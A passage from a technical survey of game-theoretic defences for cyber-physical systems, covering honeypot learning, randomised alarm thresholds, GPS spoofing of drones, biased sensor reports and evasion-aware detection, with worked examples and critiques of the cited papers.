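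This protection makes control worse, because the defender gives up the reaction that would help the system recover. The defender would also need to adopt the policy in advance and hide its reactions as a general rule, because it cannot decide to bluff about a weakness it does not know it has.

### Learning from frequencies

Xu and colleagues study an attacker who estimates the defender's strategy from past play in their honeypot game, where the behaviour of normal nodes is fixed. The attacker, as the receiver, sees whether each node shows high or low activity and decides whether to attack it. Nature draws the node's type afresh in every round, so the attacker can't use evidence about one node to infer the type of the next. Over time, however, the attacker can learn how often honeypots show high activity.

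Both sides use fictitious play, a simple learning rule in which each player assumes that the opponent's past frequencies are a fixed strategy and chooses the best response to them. For the defender this is easy, because it sees how often the attacker attacks nodes of each kind. The attacker sees the overall share of high-activity nodes, $P_H$, but not which of them are honeypots. To separate the two, the attacker must already know the share of honeypots, $p$, and the probability γ that a normal node shows high activity. The estimate for honeypots is then

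$$\hat{d} = \frac{P_H-\gamma}{p}+\gamma.$$

In one simulation, 28.9% of the nodes are honeypots and γ is 0.5. If 45% of all nodes show high activity, the attacker estimates that honeypots do so about 33% of the time. An attacker who wrongly believed that γ was 0.55 would estimate 20% from the same data.

Such a mistake would benefit the defender. Attacking a high-activity node gains the attacker 30 if the node is normal and loses 110 if it is a honeypot, so the attacker is indifferent when 21% of these nodes are honeypots. With the wrong γ, play would settle with the attacker believing the share was 21% when it was actually 29%. Each attack on a high-activity node would then lose about 10 on average, instead of breaking even. An attacker who could tell afterwards which targets had been honeypots would notice the error, but the learning rule does not use that information.

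Xu and colleagues prove that fictitious play converges to the game's unique equilibrium if γ does not equal one exceptional value and the defender sets the share of honeypots slightly off its calculated optimum. Two kinds of equilibrium meet at the optimum itself, so play might not settle on the one the defender wants. To prove convergence, they rewrite the game as a table with two honeypot strategies and four attacker strategies, then apply a known theorem on fictitious play in games of that shape.

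That theorem assumes that each player observes the other's complete strategy choice in every round. In the honeypot algorithm, a round reveals the attacker's response to only one kind of node, and the honeypot's choice is mixed with the random behaviour of normal nodes. The estimates should become accurate over time, but the proof does not show that the noisy process converges as the idealised one does.

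The simulations suggest that play approaches the equilibrium. With γ at 0.5, the attacker ends up attacking about 80% of high-activity nodes and no low-activity ones, which matches the equilibrium. With γ at 0.85, the equilibrium is to attack every node, yet the attack rate given in the text for low-activity nodes is zero. This is probably a misprint, since the defender's reported payoff approaches a value it would get only if the attacker attacked those nodes too.

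In the first simulation, the attacker's frequencies took about 10,000 rounds to settle. Attacking thousands of nodes would reveal a lot to the defender about the attacker's methods, and honeypots exist to collect this information. The game represents the information as a fixed gain for each attack on a honeypot, but the defender never uses it to change the network.

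## Keeping the detector's threshold unpredictable

Umsonst and colleagues accept that an attacker who has studied a control system for long enough may know almost everything about it, and they ask what the defender gains by keeping the current alarm threshold secret. At the start of each period, the defender draws the threshold at random from a fixed list. The attacker knows the list and can work out the probabilities, but does not know which threshold is in use.

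In every other respect the attacker has the advantage. They know the model, the noise statistics, the controller and the filter's current estimate. They read every sensor and can replace every reading, so they determine all the residuals. The defender does not know what the attacker wants, or whether there is an attacker at all. One attacker might want to disturb the level in the first tank of a plant, and another the level in the third. Each possible aim is a type, and the defender assigns a probability to each, for example from a risk assessment.

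This is a Bayesian game with simultaneous choices, not a signalling game, because the defender fixes the threshold before any reading arrives and never revises its belief about the attacker's aim. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the defender chooses threshold probabilities that minimise its average loss over all attacker types, and each type chooses its best attack against those probabilities.

The game is still relevant to how far a stealthy attacker can go. The attacker in the digital-twin game places every report exactly on a threshold, which requires knowing where the threshold is.

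Changing the detector's threshold unpredictably is a moving target defence. Other such defences switch between sensors or add a random signal to the system, either of which can make control less accurate. Changing the threshold does not affect the process, because the detector is outside the control loop.

### From endless attacks to a small table

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms. Let $T_i$ be the average number of steps between false alarms under threshold $i$, with the thresholds numbered from lowest to highest. The defender's loss is the damage from the attack plus $c/T_i$ for false alarms, where $c$ is a weighting factor. The attacker's gain equals the damage if no alarm occurs during the attack, and is zero otherwise.

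False readings can take any value, so the attacker has infinitely many attacks to choose from. But suppose we sort the attacks by the lowest threshold that they pass. All the attacks in one group succeed against exactly the same thresholds, so the attacker only ever needs the most damaging one. With $m$ thresholds, that leaves $m$ attacks. Call the damage from the best attack in group $j$ $I_j$. The defender's cost is then

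$$\frac{c}{T_i} + I_j \ \text{ if } j \le i, \qquad \frac{c}{T_i} \ \text{ if } j > i,$$

and one period of the game fits in a table with $m$ rows and $m$ columns for each type of attacker.

An invented example with two thresholds and one type shows how the game works. The low threshold produces six false alarms per period and the high one produces one, and each false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss for the defender. A small attack stays below both thresholds and does 8 units of damage. A large attack stays below only the high threshold and does 10.

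| | Small attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | defender pays 14, attacker gains 8 | defender pays 6, attacker gains 0 |
| High threshold | defender pays 9, attacker gains 8 | defender pays 11, attacker gains 10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender uses the high threshold, the attacker prefers the large attack, which leads the defender to prefer the low threshold. The attacker then switches to the small attack, and the defender prefers the high threshold again.

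In equilibrium, the defender uses the low threshold in 20% of periods. A large attack then succeeds 80% of the time, so its average gain is 8, the same as a small attack's. The attacker chooses each attack half the time, which makes the defender indifferent between the low and high thresholds.

| Defender's policy | False alarms per period | Expected damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| always high | 1 | 10 | 11 |
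| always low | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| low in 20% of periods | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Using the low threshold one time in five limits the expected damage as much as always using it, with a third of the false alarms. This mix causes twice as many false alarms as the high threshold alone, but the reduction in damage outweighs the increase.

The defender can use the low threshold rarely only because the two attacks do similar damage. If the small attack did 2 units of damage instead of 8, the defender would have to use the low threshold 80% of the time to make the large attack no more attractive than the small one.

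The example also assumes that an attacker gains nothing once an alarm occurs. Umsonst and colleagues call this a strong assumption that mostly benefits the defender. They justify it by the need to react quickly in critical infrastructure and by the investment that an exposed attacker would lose. Suppose a large attack did 5 units of damage before the operators stopped it. The defender would then need to use the low threshold 40% of the time to limit the attacker's gain to 8. The defender's total loss under that policy would be 11, no lower than if it always used the high threshold.

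### When randomising is an equilibrium

With more than two thresholds, the two sides chase each other in the same way. If the attacker is sure to choose attack $j$, the defender's best response is either the next threshold down, which just catches it, or the highest threshold, which at least avoids false alarms. The chase can therefore end only at the highest threshold. Umsonst and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with a random threshold exists if and only if

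$$\frac{c}{T_{m-1}} - \frac{c}{T_m} \le \sum_\phi \pi_\phi I_m^\phi,$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the probability of type $\phi$. The left side is what the defender saves in false alarms by using the highest threshold instead of the second highest. The right side is the average damage from attacks that only the highest threshold lets through. If the saving is larger, the defender should always use the highest threshold. In the invented example, the saving is 5 and the damage is 10.

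For a single known type there is a closed formula. Let $\ell$ be the lowest threshold that the defender uses. Then

$$\Pr(\text{threshold } j \text{ or higher}) = \frac{I_\ell}{I_j} \qquad \text{for } j \ge \ell.$$

An attack that does twice as much damage as $I_\ell$ succeeds half as often, so every attack from $\ell$ upwards has the same expected gain. The attacker chooses attack $j$ with probability

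$$\frac{c}{I_j}\left(\frac{1}{T_{j-1}} - \frac{1}{T_j}\right) \qquad \text{for } j > \ell,$$

and attack $\ell$ the rest of the time. Raising the threshold by one step then adds exactly as much expected damage as it saves in false alarms. The number $\ell$ is the lowest one for which the attacker's probabilities do not add up to more than 1.

The cost of a false alarm and the chance that an attacker is present affect the defender's strategy only through $\ell$. If attacks are less likely, the defender stops using its lowest thresholds.

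The number of ways to assign an attack to each type grows quickly with the number of types. Six thresholds and five types give 7,776 assignments. Umsonst and colleagues avoid listing them by solving a linear program, which needs only 42 variables in this case.

### The four-tank example

The method is tested on a simulated process with four connected water tanks, two sensors and a chi-square detector. An attack lasts 1,000 steps of half a second each. There are four types of attacker, each trying to push the water level in a different tank as far as possible from normal, and a fifth type represents no attacker. An attacker's gain is the square of the average deviation in its target tank at the end of the attack.

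The defender chooses among six thresholds, which give an average of ten to a million steps between false alarms. Umsonst and colleagues consider three sets of probabilities for the types. In the first, there is a 60% chance of no attacker and a 10% chance for each tank that it is the target. In the second, an attack is certain and all four tanks are equally likely targets. In the third, an attack is also certain, but the target is almost always tank 1 or 2, where an attack can do more damage.

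| Average steps between false alarms | Use of the threshold, first and second cases | Use of the threshold, third case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 33% |

These numbers follow the formula for a single type, although the defender faces several, because the damage is proportional to the threshold whichever tank the attacker chooses. With two sensors, the chi-square threshold for $T$ steps between false alarms is $2\ln T$, so raising $T$ from a thousand to a million only doubles the threshold and the damage. An attack sized for the highest threshold must therefore succeed half as often as one sized for a thousand steps, so the defender uses the highest threshold half the time in the first two cases.

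The example is also a weak test of the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's aims, because all the attackers agree on how the attacks compare. Only the average damage therefore matters to the defender. That average is 40% as large in the first case as in the second, yet the defender's strategy is the same in both. A harder test would include an attacker who gains nothing until a tank overflows.

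Umsonst and colleagues also solve the game for one known attacker, who targets whichever tank offers the largest gain. The defender's probabilities are the same as in the third case. The attacker has a 47% chance of choosing an attack that passes the 100-step threshold and a 49% chance of choosing one that passes only the 1,000-step threshold and above. Larger attacks account for the remaining 4%.

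Based on the published probabilities, randomizing the threshold reduces the defender's total loss by 19%, from 844 to 685, compared with the best fixed threshold if the attacker knew it. That fixed threshold has 1,000 steps between false alarms, and its total consists of 43 from false alarms and 801 from the attack. With the random threshold, the loss from false alarms rises to 152, but the damage from the attack falls to 534.

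Nearly all the extra false alarms come from the one-third of periods that use the 100-step threshold. Umsonst and colleagues conclude that the mere threat of a low threshold, used with low probability, forces attackers to limit the damage. In their example, however, the defender applies the lowest threshold in use a quarter to a third of the time, which is more than occasional.

The model may also make attacks too easy to hide. An attack that stays below the 100-step threshold causes no alarms in 1,000 steps, whereas normal operation would cause about ten and has only about a 0.004% chance of causing none. As with other zero-alarm attacks, a defender who counted alarms would notice, but the defender in this game reacts only to an alarm.

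### If the attacker watches first

Umsonst and colleagues warn that an attacker who observes the switching pattern before acting might gain more. For future work, they suggest a Stackelberg version of the game, in which the defender commits to its probabilities first. The software that planned random checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport used a Stackelberg model (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, 2014).

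Whether the threshold stays unpredictable depends on what the attacker can observe. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) distinguishes committing to a probability distribution from revealing the choice drawn from it. The attacker gains nothing new from learning the distribution here, because in equilibrium it already responds to the correct probabilities. Umsonst and colleagues make this point when discussing their assumptions.

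Committing first cannot lead the defender to choose different probabilities in the threshold game, although it can change the outcome in other games. In one small game that Korzhyk and colleagues describe, the first player gets 1 when both sides move simultaneously and 2.5 by committing to a random strategy. In the threshold game, the defender's cost from an attack equals the attacker's gain, and the cost of false alarms depends only on the defender's own choice. Adding the false-alarm cost to the attacker's payoff would therefore make the game zero-sum without changing which attack is best. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the simultaneous and Stackelberg solutions coincide in finite zero-sum games. The same argument works with several attacker types, because the defender's expected damage is the average of their gains.

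The warning therefore applies to situations outside the model. The attacker's gain may not match the defender's loss, for instance because the attacker values publicity or has to pay for the attack. The pattern may also reveal the current threshold, for instance because the defender alternates thresholds instead of drawing them independently.

In the invented example, an attacker who knew the current threshold would always choose the largest attack that passes it and gain 9.6 on average. The defender's total loss would then be 11.6, more than the 11 it loses by always using the high threshold. The alarms could reveal the threshold: in the four-tank example, an attacker who could see them would need only a few hundred steps to tell the 100-step threshold from the highest one. A defender who randomises the threshold must therefore hide its alarms as well.

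In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) assume the threshold is not secret. The defender commits to it first, and the attacker, who can compute it, chooses when to start the attack. The detector always detects the attack eventually, but a higher threshold delays detection. The damage per step varies with time. For example, an attack on a water network does more harm when demand is high.

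One method first finds the best fixed threshold by trying every possible delay and starting time. It then varies the threshold on a schedule, with a penalty for each change, so that the detector is more sensitive when an attack would do the most damage. In simulations of a water network, the schedule outperforms the fixed threshold even when the attacker knows the schedule. The method does not cover attacks that never trigger the detector.

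### Other uses of a random threshold

Kung, Dey and Shi (2017), in *Optimal Stealthy Attack under KL Divergence and Countermeasure with Randomized Threshold*, randomise the Kullback-Leibler divergence above which an attack counts as detectable. If this limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and Δ, an attack with divergence $D$ below Δ is detectable with probability $D/\Delta$. Even a weak attack therefore carries some risk, whereas an attacker facing a fixed limit could go right up to it without any. An attacker who accepts a 50% risk must keep the divergence to at most half of Δ, so a smaller Δ reduces the damage. The model does not account for false alarms, so lowering Δ has no drawback for the defender, and the model cannot be used to decide how strict the limit should be.

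Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic detection against deception attacks in CPS*, vary the detector's triggering threshold partly because this lets them evaluate its performance analytically. With a standard chi-square detector, it is usually difficult to calculate how accurate the estimates are. They then add a countermeasure, study the game between the system and the attacker, and extend the analysis to several sensors. The work builds on an idea from Li and Chen (2016), *Stochastic Detector against linear deception attacks on remote state estimation*.

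A fixed threshold complicates the calculation if the filter uses only the readings that pass the test. The test cuts off the tails of the residual's distribution, so the residuals that pass are no longer Gaussian. *Distributed filtering under false data injection attacks* replaces the fixed threshold with a random rule to keep the residuals Gaussian.

A simple rule for one sensor shows how this can work. Let $r$ be the residual in standard deviations, and accept the reading with probability $e^{-\kappa r^2/2}$. This amounts to drawing a new threshold for $r^2$ at every step from an exponential distribution with mean $2/\kappa$. The accepted residuals then have a density proportional to

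$$e^{-r^2/2}\times e^{-\kappa r^2/2} = e^{-(1+\kappa)r^2/2},$$

which is again Gaussian, with variance $1/(1+\kappa)$.

The rule is convenient but worse at detecting large residuals. With κ = 0.108, it rejects 5% of honest readings, as many as a chi-square test with a threshold of 3.84. But it accepts a residual of three standard deviations 61% of the time and one of five standard deviations 26% of the time, while the chi-square test rejects both.

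## How priors, lying costs, commitment and limited reasoning change the equilibrium

In the threshold game, it makes no difference whether the defender commits first, because the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. In most signalling games, the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, and the outcome can change when the sides start from different priors, when sending a false message reduces the sender's payoff, when one side must commit to a strategy first, or when the players think only a few steps ahead.

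### Disagreement about the prior

Sarıtaş, Gezici and Yüksel (2018), in *Binary Signaling under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Game*, let the sender and receiver hold different priors. A fuller version with proofs followed as *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (2019). The sender knows which of two hypotheses is true, for instance whether a valve is leaking, and assigns a signal level to each, within a power limit. The receiver sees the signal with Gaussian noise added and decides which hypothesis is true. If the sender uses the same level for both, the receiver learns nothing from the signal and has to rely on its prior.

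Suppose both sides want the right decision and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but the receiver thinks that 20% of valves leak and the sender thinks 5%. If they choose their strategies simultaneously, this disagreement does not prevent an informative equilibrium, in which the sender puts the two signal levels as far apart as it can. The level sent for a leak affects only the mistakes made when there is a leak, so a clearer signal always helps, and the sender's prior changes only how much. Neither side needs to know the other's prior.

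A sender that commits first may prefer to reveal nothing. Suppose the sender puts the probability of a leak at 5%, the receiver puts it at 20%, and the signal levels can be at most two noise standard deviations apart. Even with the levels that far apart, the sender expects the receiver to decide wrongly 6.2% of the time, because by the sender's prior the receiver is too ready to believe in a leak. If the sender uses the same level whether or not there is a leak, the receiver always decides that there is none, and the sender expects this to be wrong only 5% of the time. The sender therefore uses the same level in both cases, which by the receiver's prior raises the error rate from 11% to 20%.

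| Largest distance between the levels, in noise standard deviations | Sender's probability of a leak below which it sends nothing useful (receiver's prior: 20%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.7% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 6.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% |

Sarıtaş and colleagues conclude that communication between two sides with the same goal is robust to small differences in priors and costs if they move simultaneously, but not if the sender commits first. Their formulas support this conclusion only for very weak signals. With a fixed power limit, the sender tolerates some disagreement before it stops communicating, and the table shows that it tolerates much more when the signal is stronger.

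### Opposed interests in the same test

Now suppose the two hypotheses are that a sensor is honest or malicious, and that both types want the receiver to judge them honest. When the players move simultaneously, both types push their signal as far as they can in the direction the receiver associates with honesty. If the honest sensor can reach a level of 3 and the malicious one only 1, the receiver can still tell them apart fairly well. As in Spence's job market, the signal is informative because one type cannot copy the other's.

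If the malicious sensor can send more extreme levels than the honest one, the players keep changing their strategies. The receiver learns that the higher level comes from the malicious type, so it starts to associate low levels with honesty. Both types then switch to low levels, but the malicious type goes lower, so the receiver has to reverse its rule again.

A babbling equilibrium always exists, as in cheap talk. Sarıtaş and colleagues state in the 2018 paper that this case has no equilibrium, arguing that a receiver relying on its prior would invite the sender to manipulate it, but the 2019 version corrects the table. Where the table lists a "unique informative equilibrium", that equilibrium is unique only among informative ones, since the babbling equilibrium also exists. Both versions consider only deterministic signals, which excludes the partially separating equilibria of earlier sections.

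A sender who wants the receiver to be wrong under both hypotheses reveals nothing in the simultaneous game, but with commitment it may do better by revealing a little. In a numerical example, the sender cares only about how often the receiver is wrong. It could set its signal levels 20 noise standard deviations apart, but it chooses a distance of only 0.47. One hypothesis is true 75% of the time, so a receiver without a signal always chooses it and is wrong 25% of the time. Wrongly choosing that hypothesis gives the receiver a loss of 0.9, while the opposite mistake gives a loss of 0.4, so with even a faint signal the receiver sometimes switches to the less likely hypothesis. This raises its error rate to 31% but lowers its expected loss from 0.225 to 0.205, so both players benefit from the signal.

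### False positions for a drone

These tests impose no lying cost on an attacker who stays within the power limit. *Strategic Defense Against Deceptive Civilian GPS Spoofing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Zhang and Zhu, 2017) adds one. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so an attacker can imitate them, and in 2012 researchers showed that they could mislead a drone into crashing this way. The sender in the game is such an attacker, called a spoofer. Its type is the drone's true position, which the spoofer knows and the drone does not. Zhang and Zhu treat latitude and longitude separately, so one coordinate is enough to follow the argument.

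When the true coordinate is $t$, the spoofer claims that it is $s$, and the drone forms an estimate $a$. The drone's cost is proportional to its squared error, $(a-t)^2$. The spoofer's cost is

$$(a-t-l)^2 + k\big[(s-t)^2 + \rho s^2\big],$$

where $l$ is how far the spoofer wants to shift the estimate and $k$ is the weight of the deception cost. The last term stands for the cost of generating and transmitting the signal.

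When deception is cheap relative to the intended shift, the spoofer prefers to pool. It makes the same claim for a whole range of true positions, and the drone can only choose the estimate that minimises its expected error over that range. When deception is dear, the equilibrium is separating. Every true position leads to a different false claim, so the drone can work backwards from the claim to the truth. In between, Zhang and Zhu find an equilibrium that pools low positions and separates high ones. Within the pool, the spoofer can still convey something. Many satellite messages encode the same position, and the choice among them can act as cheap talk of the kind that Crawford and Sobel studied. (The paper's conclusion states the rule for cheap and dear deception the wrong way round, contradicting its introduction and its numerical section.)

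In their example, coordinates run from 1 to 10, ρ is 1, and full separation begins when $k/l$ reaches about 0.154. At a ratio of 0.2, the solution to their equation has the spoofer claim the point halfway between the true position and 10. If the true position is 4, the spoofer claims 7, and the drone doubles the claim and subtracts 10 to recover 4. The spoofer gains nothing from exaggerating but has to keep doing it, because the drone expects exaggeration and would take a smaller claim to mean a position below the true one.

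That strategy is not quite an equilibrium, however. The spoofer claims 5.5 at position 1, so it never claims 5, although claiming 5 would have a lower deception cost at every position. Whatever estimate the drone formed on receiving a 5, at some true position the spoofer would like that estimate at least as well as being found out, and claiming 5 would also lower its deception cost. The error comes from assuming that the spoofer tells the truth at the highest position. If it tells the truth at the lowest one instead, its claims at a ratio of 0.2 are 1 at position 1, 5.76 at position 5 and 9.11 at position 10, and the separating equilibrium holds. This equilibrium exists from the same cut-off of 0.154 upwards, so the main conclusion about high deception costs is unchanged. Below the cut-off, the claims reach the top of the range before the true positions do, so the high positions have to share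 a claim, not the low ones.

The deception cost is also an odd measure of lying because, with ρ = 1, an honest claim at position 10 costs the spoofer $100k$, while the largest possible lie, a claim of 1, costs only $82k$. The spoofer therefore understates the position at the top of the range.

The drone in this game knows that it is under attack, how far the spoofer wants to shift it, and what lying costs, and there is no honest sender. If the drone applied the same correction to a genuine reading of 5.76, it would place itself at 5. *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks* (2026) models an interfering drone that may be legitimate or malicious and a defender that observes only the resulting signal quality. The two types pool whenever they cause the same signal quality, even at different transmit powers, and the defender's belief then stays at its prior.

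### An estimator that cannot change its mind

In most games of this kind, the sender moves first or both sides move together. In *Passive Fault-tolerant Estimation under Strategic Adversarial Bias*, Sarıtaş, Dán and Sandberg (2020) reverse the order, so that the defender fixes its estimator before the adversary decides what to report. They argue that a defender who relies on the attacker not knowing the estimator is treating an algorithm as a cryptographic secret. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows the system. This order of moves also captures the worst-case attack on a given design.

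Their example is a household with solar panels that under-reports its voltage to sell more electricity. Suppose the true voltage is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender wants an accurate estimate, and the household wants an estimate that is too low by $b$. If the defender believes the report, the household gets the estimate it wants and the mean squared error is $b^2$. If the defender ignores the report and always estimates 0.5, the error is 1/12.

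The defender can do better by committing to a short list of permitted estimates. If the list has two estimates, the best choices are $1/4 + b^2$ and $3/4 - b^2$, or 0.29 and 0.71 when $b = 0.2$. The next table compares several rules for $b = 0.2$.

| Defender's rule | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| always estimate 0.5 | 0.083 |
| choose freely after each report (best equilibrium) | 0.061 |
| believe every report | 0.040 |
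| commit to two permitted estimates | 0.039 |
| commit to three permitted estimates | 0.033 |
| commit to any estimate from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.029 |

The second row is the cheap-talk game of Crawford and Sobel, in which the defender cannot commit and does worse. If the defender uses the two permitted estimates, 0.29 and 0.71, the household reports a low voltage whenever the true value is below 0.7. Values below 0.7 average 0.35 and values above it average 0.85, so a defender who could reconsider would raise its estimates to 0.35 and 0.85. The household would then report a low voltage for values up to 0.8, and the defender would adjust again. The adjustments stop only when the household reports a low voltage for values up to 0.9, and by then the reports reveal very little. Commitment helps the defender by preventing it from changing its estimates after hearing the report.

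Sarıtaş and colleagues show that the error keeps falling as the defender adds permitted estimates. In the limit, the best rule is to accept any report between $b$ and $1-b$ and move any report outside that range to the nearer end. The benefit therefore comes from ruling out extreme estimates, not from permitting only a few. If $b$ is 0.5 or more, the defender can do no better than ignore the household.

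Hiding its bias can leave the attacker worse off. If the defender knows only that the bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, it has to allow for very large biases. Its two permitted estimates therefore move close together, to 0.42 and 0.58, and the attacker's message has little effect even when the actual bias is small. For $b$ = 0.2, the defender's error rises from 0.039 to 0.055, but the attacker's cost also rises, from 0.046 to 0.082. With two permitted estimates, any attacker whose bias is below about 0.41 would prefer the defender to know it.

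The model covers a single noiseless reading and assumes the sensor is known to be adversarial. A defender who thought the sensor was probably honest would have more reason to accept extreme reports.

### Does the detector expect to be evaded?

Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, analyse a detection problem with two kinds of detector, one that doesn't suspect evasion and one that does. Normal and abnormal users produce messages from different distributions. An attacker who knows the user's type can alter the messages before they reach the detector. The attacker wants abnormal users to go undetected, but incurs a penalty of λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the altered and original distributions.

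The unaware detector applies the classical Neyman-Pearson test, which maximises the detection rate β for a given limit on the false-alarm rate α. The attacker does not change normal users' messages. For abnormal users, it makes every message that would raise an alarm less likely by the same factor and shifts the probability to messages that pass. This multiplies the odds of detection, β/(1 − β), by $e^{-1/\lambda}$.

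| Weight of the distortion cost, λ | Detection rate of the unaware detector, if it is 80% without an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 7% |
| 0 | 0% |

Hu and colleagues model this case as a Stackelberg game with the attacker as leader, but the follower never observes the attacker's strategy and does not know that there is an attacker. In effect the detector is the committed player, as in the voltage example. The defender in that example chose its rule with the attacker's response in mind, whereas the defender here chose its rule assuming there would be no attacker.

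The aware detector plays a signalling game. It works out how the attacker would alter the messages, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and raises an alarm only if the probability that the user is normal falls below α. The attacker now has a reason to alter normal users' messages as well, because this makes the two types harder to distinguish.

For any positive, finite λ, the equilibrium is partially separating. The attacker leaves the clearest messages recognisable because disguising them would cost too much. In a middle range, it blends the normal and abnormal message distributions until the detector is indifferent between raising an alarm and not. Lower distortion costs widen this range. The ratio of a message's original likelihood under an abnormal user to that under a normal user is $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as large at the top of the range as at the bottom, which is a factor of 2.7 for λ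 = 1 and 55 for λ = 0.25.

Hu and colleagues compare the detectors by plotting detection rates against false-alarm rates. The aware detector does better than the unaware one but worse than a classical detector that faces no attacker. A fair comparison has to use the same actual false-alarm rate for both, because α means different things in the two games. It limits the share of normal users who cause an alarm in the unaware detector's game, and the chance that a given alarm is false in the aware detector's. The second limit can be far stricter. If 10% of users are abnormal and α is 5%, the aware detector raises an alarm only for messages at least 171 times as likely to come from an abnormal user as from a normal one.

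Awareness helps only if there is a lying cost or attacks are very common. When λ is zero, the attacker can give both types the same distribution of messages, so the detector has only its prior to use. With α at 5%, the detector then raises no alarms unless more than 95% of users are abnormal. If λ is infinite, the attacker alters nothing and both games reduce to ordinary hypothesis testing.

### Players who think only a few steps ahead

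An equilibrium requires each side to anticipate the other perfectly. Nguyen, Zhu and Teixeira (2025), in *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks*, point out that real attackers and defenders are usually people, who reason only a limited number of steps. In their model, the defender places a limited number of sensors on the nodes of a network. The attacker chooses a fixed number of nodes and injects false data into the data those nodes send to their neighbours, while keeping every monitored output below its alarm threshold. Both sides judge the outcome by the greatest disruption such an attack can cause.

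A level-0 defender places its sensors at random. An attacker at level $k$ responds to a defender at the same level. A defender at level $k$ prepares for the attackers at all lower levels, minimising the cost of its sensors plus the worst disruption any of those attackers could cause.

An invented example with three nodes, one sensor and one attacked node illustrates this. An attack causes disruption of 10 at node 1, 8 at node 2 or 4 at node 3, but only 1 if the sensor is on the attacked node. The sensor costs the same at every node.

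| Level | Defender's sensor | Attacker's target | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | node 3 (by chance) | node 1 | 10 |
| 1 | node 1 | node 2 | 8 |
| 2 | node 1 | node 2 | 8 |

At level 2, the defender knows that a level-1 attacker would choose node 2. But moving the sensor there would expose node 1 to a level-0 attacker, so the defender leaves the sensor at node 1, and further reasoning changes nothing. A defender who prepared only for the level just below its own would move the sensor to node 2, the next attacker would return to node 1, and their choices would keep cycling between the two nodes.

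Nguyen and colleagues prove that the attacker does best by matching the defender's level. In the example, a level-0 attacker who meets a level-1 defender attacks the monitored node and causes a disruption of only 1. They also prove that a defender one level above the attacker does at least as well as a defender at the attacker's level. Their proof assumes that both defenders spend the same amount on sensors. The proposition's condition that every sensor has the same price doesn't guarantee this, because the higher-level defender may use fewer sensors to save money and accept more disruption.

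They give a sufficient condition for the strategies to stop changing at higher levels. If ties between equally good options are always broken the same way, this must happen in any finite network, because there are only finitely many sets of nodes to attack and the attacker must eventually choose one that the defender has already prepared for. The defender's placement is then the best fixed placement against an attacker who knows it, which is the Stackelberg solution with the defender as leader. In this model, enough steps of limited reasoning therefore lead to the same result as commitment.

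That result is only the best fixed placement. In the example, a defender would reduce the average disruption from 8 to about 4.9 by putting the sensor on node 1 in 9 out of 16 periods and on node 2 in the rest, without revealing where it is in any given period.
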